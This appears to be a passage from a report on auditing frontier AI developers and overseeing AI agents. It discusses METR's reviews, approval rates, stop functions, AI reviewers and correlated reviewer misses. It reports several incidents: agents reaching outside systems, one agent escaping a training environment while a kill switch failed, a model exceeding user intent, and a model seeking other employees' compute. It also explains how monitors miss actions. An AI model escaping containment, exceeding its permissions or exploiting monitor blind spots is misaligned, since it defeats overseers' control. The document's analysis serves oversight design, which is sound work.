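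Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. They reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or how it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An outside reviewer's estimate of the risk depends heavily on which reasons for confidence the reviewer accepts. If, for illustration, limited abilities, good training and monitoring each had a one in ten chance of failing to prevent a disaster, and they failed independently, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. A reviewer who trusted only the limits on the models' abilities would have to assume a one in ten chance of failure. Of the three reasons, limited abilities is also the one that weakens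 as models improve, so the finding about July's models is weak evidence about next year's.

Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave them out, since describing what the monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But a customer who read only the public report would have overestimated the safeguards.

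Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review of the text. An unused veto can still mislead readers, because an unfavourable review might have stayed unpublished, and a reviewer who knows this may soften the wording in advance. METR published plenty of criticism, so any softening was probably limited.

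The terms were better the next month. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had, and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much of the disagreement came from better access.

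In May, an earlier review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published the original review and an updated version, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outsider can therefore influence what a developer publishes without any legal power over it. But when METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, nobody outside the company has the authority to decide.

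### Objections and replies

Giving auditors access could expose trade secrets worth protecting and security details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to try to break into their systems. A few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is a good argument that access is possible, but each additional person with access is still a risk. Companies can reduce that risk by letting auditors inspect some material without taking copies. For example, an auditor rarely needs a copy of the model to find out who can copy it.

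The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. An audit of a frontier developer requires expertise in AI evaluation, security and governance, and few organisations have all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors, and it proposes an accreditation programme with specialities. But training auditors takes time, and a law that required twice-yearly audits before enough auditors were qualified could lead to hurried work by whoever was available.

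Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. If an audit cost $5 million, two a year would take 2 per cent of the revenue of a developer that only just met the draft Act's threshold, and 0.05 per cent for a developer with $20 billion. The same audits would take half the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million. A revenue threshold spares start-ups this expense, but it also exempts small companies that can train a dangerous model because investors pay for the computing power.

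An audit may also reassure people more than it should. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The science of whether an AI system might escape human control is young. There are no settled ways to measure the risk, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check, so an auditor who certified a model as safe would be guessing.

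This objection is strong against the part of the draft Act under which auditors judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but weaker against audits of what a company did. Without a theory of how AI might escape control, an auditor can already find out whether the company ran the tests it promised before a launch, who could copy the model, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. An audit report could separate firm conclusions about the company's conduct from an openly uncertain opinion about the risk. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra proposes, would also let other experts test that opinion.

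Finally, the company may capture its auditor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a blog post by SE Gyges (2026), argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The post responds to Amodei's promise in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

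METR's published criticisms are evidence that it has not become Anthropic's mouthpiece, but they don't resolve the concern about authority. An embedded evaluator who finds something serious can publish it only as far as the agreement allows, and the company can end the agreement. A legal right of access, as in the draft Act, would remove that power. Neither that right nor a change in who pays would address friendships and shared offices. For those, a law would need rules on personal conflicts of interest like the ones accountants follow, and there would have to be enough qualified people outside the developers' social circle to replace the auditors who had to withdraw.

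## Overseeing AI agents, and using AI systems as reviewers

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. It can act every few seconds, whereas an auditor visits only occasionally. Suppose our lender gives applicants' complaints to an agent. It looks up the file, asks for a payslip, corrects the recorded income, reruns the scoring model and writes to the applicant. In an eight-hour day it takes about 3,000 actions, or one every ten seconds.

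### What changes when a system acts

A wrong draft does no harm until someone sends it, whereas an agent's mistake can take effect at once, and the next steps build on it. If the agent attaches a payslip to the wrong file, it then corrects the wrong income and reruns the wrong score. Small error rates also add up. If a complaint takes 50 actions and the agent gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, so more than one complaint in five would contain a mistake.

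Actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Opening an applicant's bank statement and sending an email are both routine, but emailing the statement to a different applicant is a data breach. A reviewer who sees one action at a time might approve both.

The lender therefore has to control what the agent may do as well as what it may see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls these action control and access control, and treats recommending, deciding and executing as separate powers. The lender could let the agent read accounts and recommend refunds, but leave the payment to an officer.

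### Where to put the person

| Arrangement | At the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | An officer approves all 3,000 actions | At 20 seconds each, this takes almost 17 hours a day |
| Approve only consequential or irreversible actions | An officer approves about 60 refunds, letters and changes to credit records | Someone must decide in advance which actions count |
| Sample afterwards | An officer checks 150 of yesterday's actions | Any harm has already happened |
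| Monitor with power to stop | A person or a program watches and can halt the agent | Someone must notice the problem in time |

With the second arrangement, an officer could spend five minutes on each of the 60 actions and finish in five hours. Whether the lender can undo an action is often a better guide to whether it needs approval than the amount of money involved. A wrong internal note is easy to correct, but a false default reported to a credit agency could make the applicant lose a flat before anyone notices. Any action the lender forgot to classify should also need approval.

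Sampling is a poor way to catch rare errors. If three of the day's 3,000 actions are harmful, a sample of 150 will include at least one of them on about one day in seven. Sampling is more useful for estimating how often the agent makes mistakes in actions taken without approval. The lender could sensibly combine the last three arrangements by requiring approval for irreversible actions, sampling the rest and monitoring throughout.

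A company should also test whether an agent is isolated instead of assuming it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that OpenAI's agents reached real outside systems during tests in 2026.

### What users do when an agent asks permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, accepted 93 per cent of its requests for permission. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. These users were not necessarily careless, because most of the requests were probably safe.

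In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask. But even if people caught three times as many such commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

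Users seem to pay more attention to plans. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although this figure does not measure how well they catch faulty plans, because they may reject a sound plan when they prefer another. The lender could ask an officer to approve the agent's plan for each complaint, and require fresh approval for any action outside it.

Frequent approval requests also encourage people to turn off permission checks, so requiring a person to approve every action can result in no human approval at all. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

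Experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt more often. jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that the use of automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these users as interrupting more often when something seems unusual. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have moved from gate to switch. The interruption rate alone doesn't show whether this is safer, because users may interrupt when they change their minds as well as when they spot an error.

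### Stopping an agent

A person who monitors an agent needs a stop function that works quickly. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment in September. The company's kill switch failed during the incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Our lender's agent would take about 900 actions in the two and a half hours OpenAI needed to stop its agent.

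OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The lender's agent would take only three or four actions in that time. But if a monitor took 20 minutes to raise an alarm and a manager took another ten to respond, the agent would take 180 actions before the 35 seconds began. The lender should therefore rehearse a stop and time it from the first sign of trouble to the agent's last action.

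A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. When a job requests more model output, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run. Temporarily stored permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until service returns.

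When Control Room fails, work stops, whereas an ordinary switch lets work continue when the person in charge of the switch is absent. A fault in the stop system therefore also interrupts legitimate work. That may be tolerable in a laboratory but dangerous in a hospital, where the safe state might be a return to manual procedures.

Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for services to customers. Our lender would need its own way to stop its agent and deal with the unfinished work. After a stop, a payment the agent already submitted may still go out, and an applicant's file may show the corrected income next to the old score. A list of each job's completed actions would let an officer finish the job or reverse it.

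Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to the education technology publication THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, but a company still needs a way to stop it if training fails. Refusing further output is one way, because it does not depend on the model accepting shutdown.

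The stop function also depends on the person in charge of it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers must understand the system, have the power to change what it does, be in control of their own actions and intend to do the job properly. Ditz and colleagues, who include staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warn that attackers may target the oversight itself. At the lender, someone who took over the overseer's account could dismiss a genuine alarm, so that account needs strong protection.

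### AI systems as reviewers

People cannot check everything an agent does, so developers use other AI systems as reviewers. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file go ahead without review, and a separate Claude model judges the riskier ones. This reviewer receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence its decision. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

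In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the reviewer allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The results were weaker for actions that Claude had actually attempted. Anthropic tested the original reviewer on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A similar error at the lender would be treating an applicant's "please sort this out" as permission to delete a record.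 The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, though a false alarm usually does little harm because the agent can try another way.

Anthropic then had Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, test the reviewer with artificial attacks, and improved the reviewer in response. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent, but neither figure applies to ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

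Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If repeats of a scenario tend to have the same result, the test is closer to 72 independent cases than 720, and the highest plausible success rate is about 4 per cent rather than 0.4 per cent.

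OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of AI review: checks on a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

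In an account of long-running agents, OpenAI reports that new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions when it replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity, including one in which the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources. A bank might well consider that serious, so a buyer should ask a supplier what "low severity" means.

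The case for AI review is strong when there is too much work for people to read. The bank sends 4,000 refusal letters a month, of which 80 are wrong. An AI reviewer that caught 80 per cent of the wrong letters and flagged 0.4 per cent of the correct ones would flag about 64 wrong letters and 16 correct ones. If officers rewrote all 80 flagged letters properly, 16 wrong letters would still go out, half as many as when officers read everything.

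Those rates are assumptions, and the lender can't take them from tests on software commands. It would have to validate the reviewer on refusal letters, and again whenever the supplier updated it. An AI reviewer's mistakes can also be more systematic than a team's, because a reviewer that misunderstands a rule may misapply it to every letter, while several officers may each miss different things.

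### Why several AI reviewers can count as one or two

If the same model writes the letters and checks them, both systems have learned from the same text, so the reviewer will probably accept the writer's explanation of self-employed income even if it is wrong. Models also tend to prefer text they would have written themselves, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note. Other shared components cause the same problem. If both systems look up last year's lending policy, the reviewer will confirm a reason that is out of date.

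Overlap between two reviewers' misses can greatly increase the number of errors that get past both. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of 1,000 wrong letters. About ten letters get past both if their misses are unrelated (a correlation, ρ, of 0), about 55 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if they miss exactly the same letters (ρ = 1).

A formula from survey sampling converts a number of reviewers, n, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

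n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula assumes that all reviewers have the same miss rate, p, and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The average result of n independent reviewers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The formula gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would have the same variance as that of the n correlated reviewers.

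| Reviewers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit, 1/ρ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Five reviewers at a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent reviewers, and adding more never raises that above two. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. They also cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some problems are hard for everyone.

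People and AI systems may have less overlap in what they miss. The counts from Anthropic's experiment imply a correlation of about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the AI reviewer's. But the testers caught so little that they added almost nothing. A second reviewer therefore has to be competent as well as independent.

The formula describes how much information the votes contain on average, but not how many errors every reviewer misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations that both fit a miss rate of 10 per cent and the correlation among the nine judges. If some errors fool every reviewer, all nine judges could miss about 46 of 1,000 wrong letters, but that number might be only about 9 if errors merely range from easy to hard. Results from pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these explanations, so a tester would need at least three reviewers to check the same letters.

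A different kind of check may be more useful than another model. A simple program that compares the income quoted in a letter with the income on file shares no training data with the model that wrote the letter. But it checks only what its programmer thought of, and it doesn't help if the income on file is wrong.

### Grading the independence of a review

The table sets out what each grade means in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, which dates from September 2026.

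| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the two systems share? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or supplier that holds the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Only someone who falsified a record before it was sealed |
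| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component or data source | Only someone who broke the secure hardware or proof system |

The lowest grade determines the overall result because someone seeking an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weak point. A supplier that does not disclose which components it uses can score no higher than 1 for shared components. A named person, rather than an AI system, must issue the final opinion.

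Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to an agent that matches invoices with orders. For four types of fault, they calculate the share of the agent's missed faults that an audit would find and report.

| Audit | Three grades | Overall | Faults found and reported, worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, supplier's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
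| Outside firm, same model family, sealed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models and fixed checks, secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, otherwise the same | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

On these figures, an internal team with different technology does far better than an outside firm with the agent's own model. But the percentages come from assumptions, not from tests on real agents. For the two fault types that the second audit can detect, the calculated rate is 5.9 per cent. This assumes that a system misses 90 per cent of the faults missed by another of the same family, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. Other plausible values give rates from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The 77.3 per cent figure falls to 45.8 per cent under a less favourable assumption about the fixed checks.

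The second audit's worst result is zero regardless of those two values, because of a separate assumption that some faults leave no trace in logs the operator can rewrite. The calculation leaves out false alarms and any testing that human auditors do themselves.

Anthropic's results suggest that the assumed overlap may be too high for some tasks. Its reviewer and agent come from the same company, so they would get at most grade 1 for shared components. At that grade, a reviewer in the model catches 29 per cent of the faults the agent missed, but Anthropic's caught 83 per cent of the 52 real cases. Recognising a dangerous action may be easier than avoiding it in the middle of a task. However, those cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged later, so they would not include dangers that went unnoticed.

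The lowest-grade rule is also a simplification. In the calculation, the internal team with different technology is graded 1 overall but outperforms an audit graded 2 on all three questions, which finds 45.8 per cent of the worst type. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Our lender could see from "1, 3, 3", but not from "grade 1", that the only weakness is who controls the auditor.

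### What guidance for agents asks

NIST's risk framework was written before most companies used agents, and it does not specify which of an agent's actions need approval. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose work includes agents' security and identity. Identity matters to the lender because its records should show which agent changed a file and on whose authority. The lender can apply the framework's general outcome on defined oversight processes (MAP 3.5) to approvals, and its outcome on deactivating a system (MANAGE 2.4) to stopping an agent.

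Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework calls on organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions, for example before an irreversible one. It also asks them to check that human oversight remains effective, because people may come to trust an agent that has been reliable. A lender that followed this advice would test its officers by planting dangerous requests late in a shift, when they are most likely to approve a request without checking it.

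The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit (September 2026) recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logs that make a system auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not specify how independent the testers must be or require logs that reveal tampering. A public body could follow this advice and still get grade 0 for its audit if a separate team used the agent's own model to check logs that the operator could rewrite.
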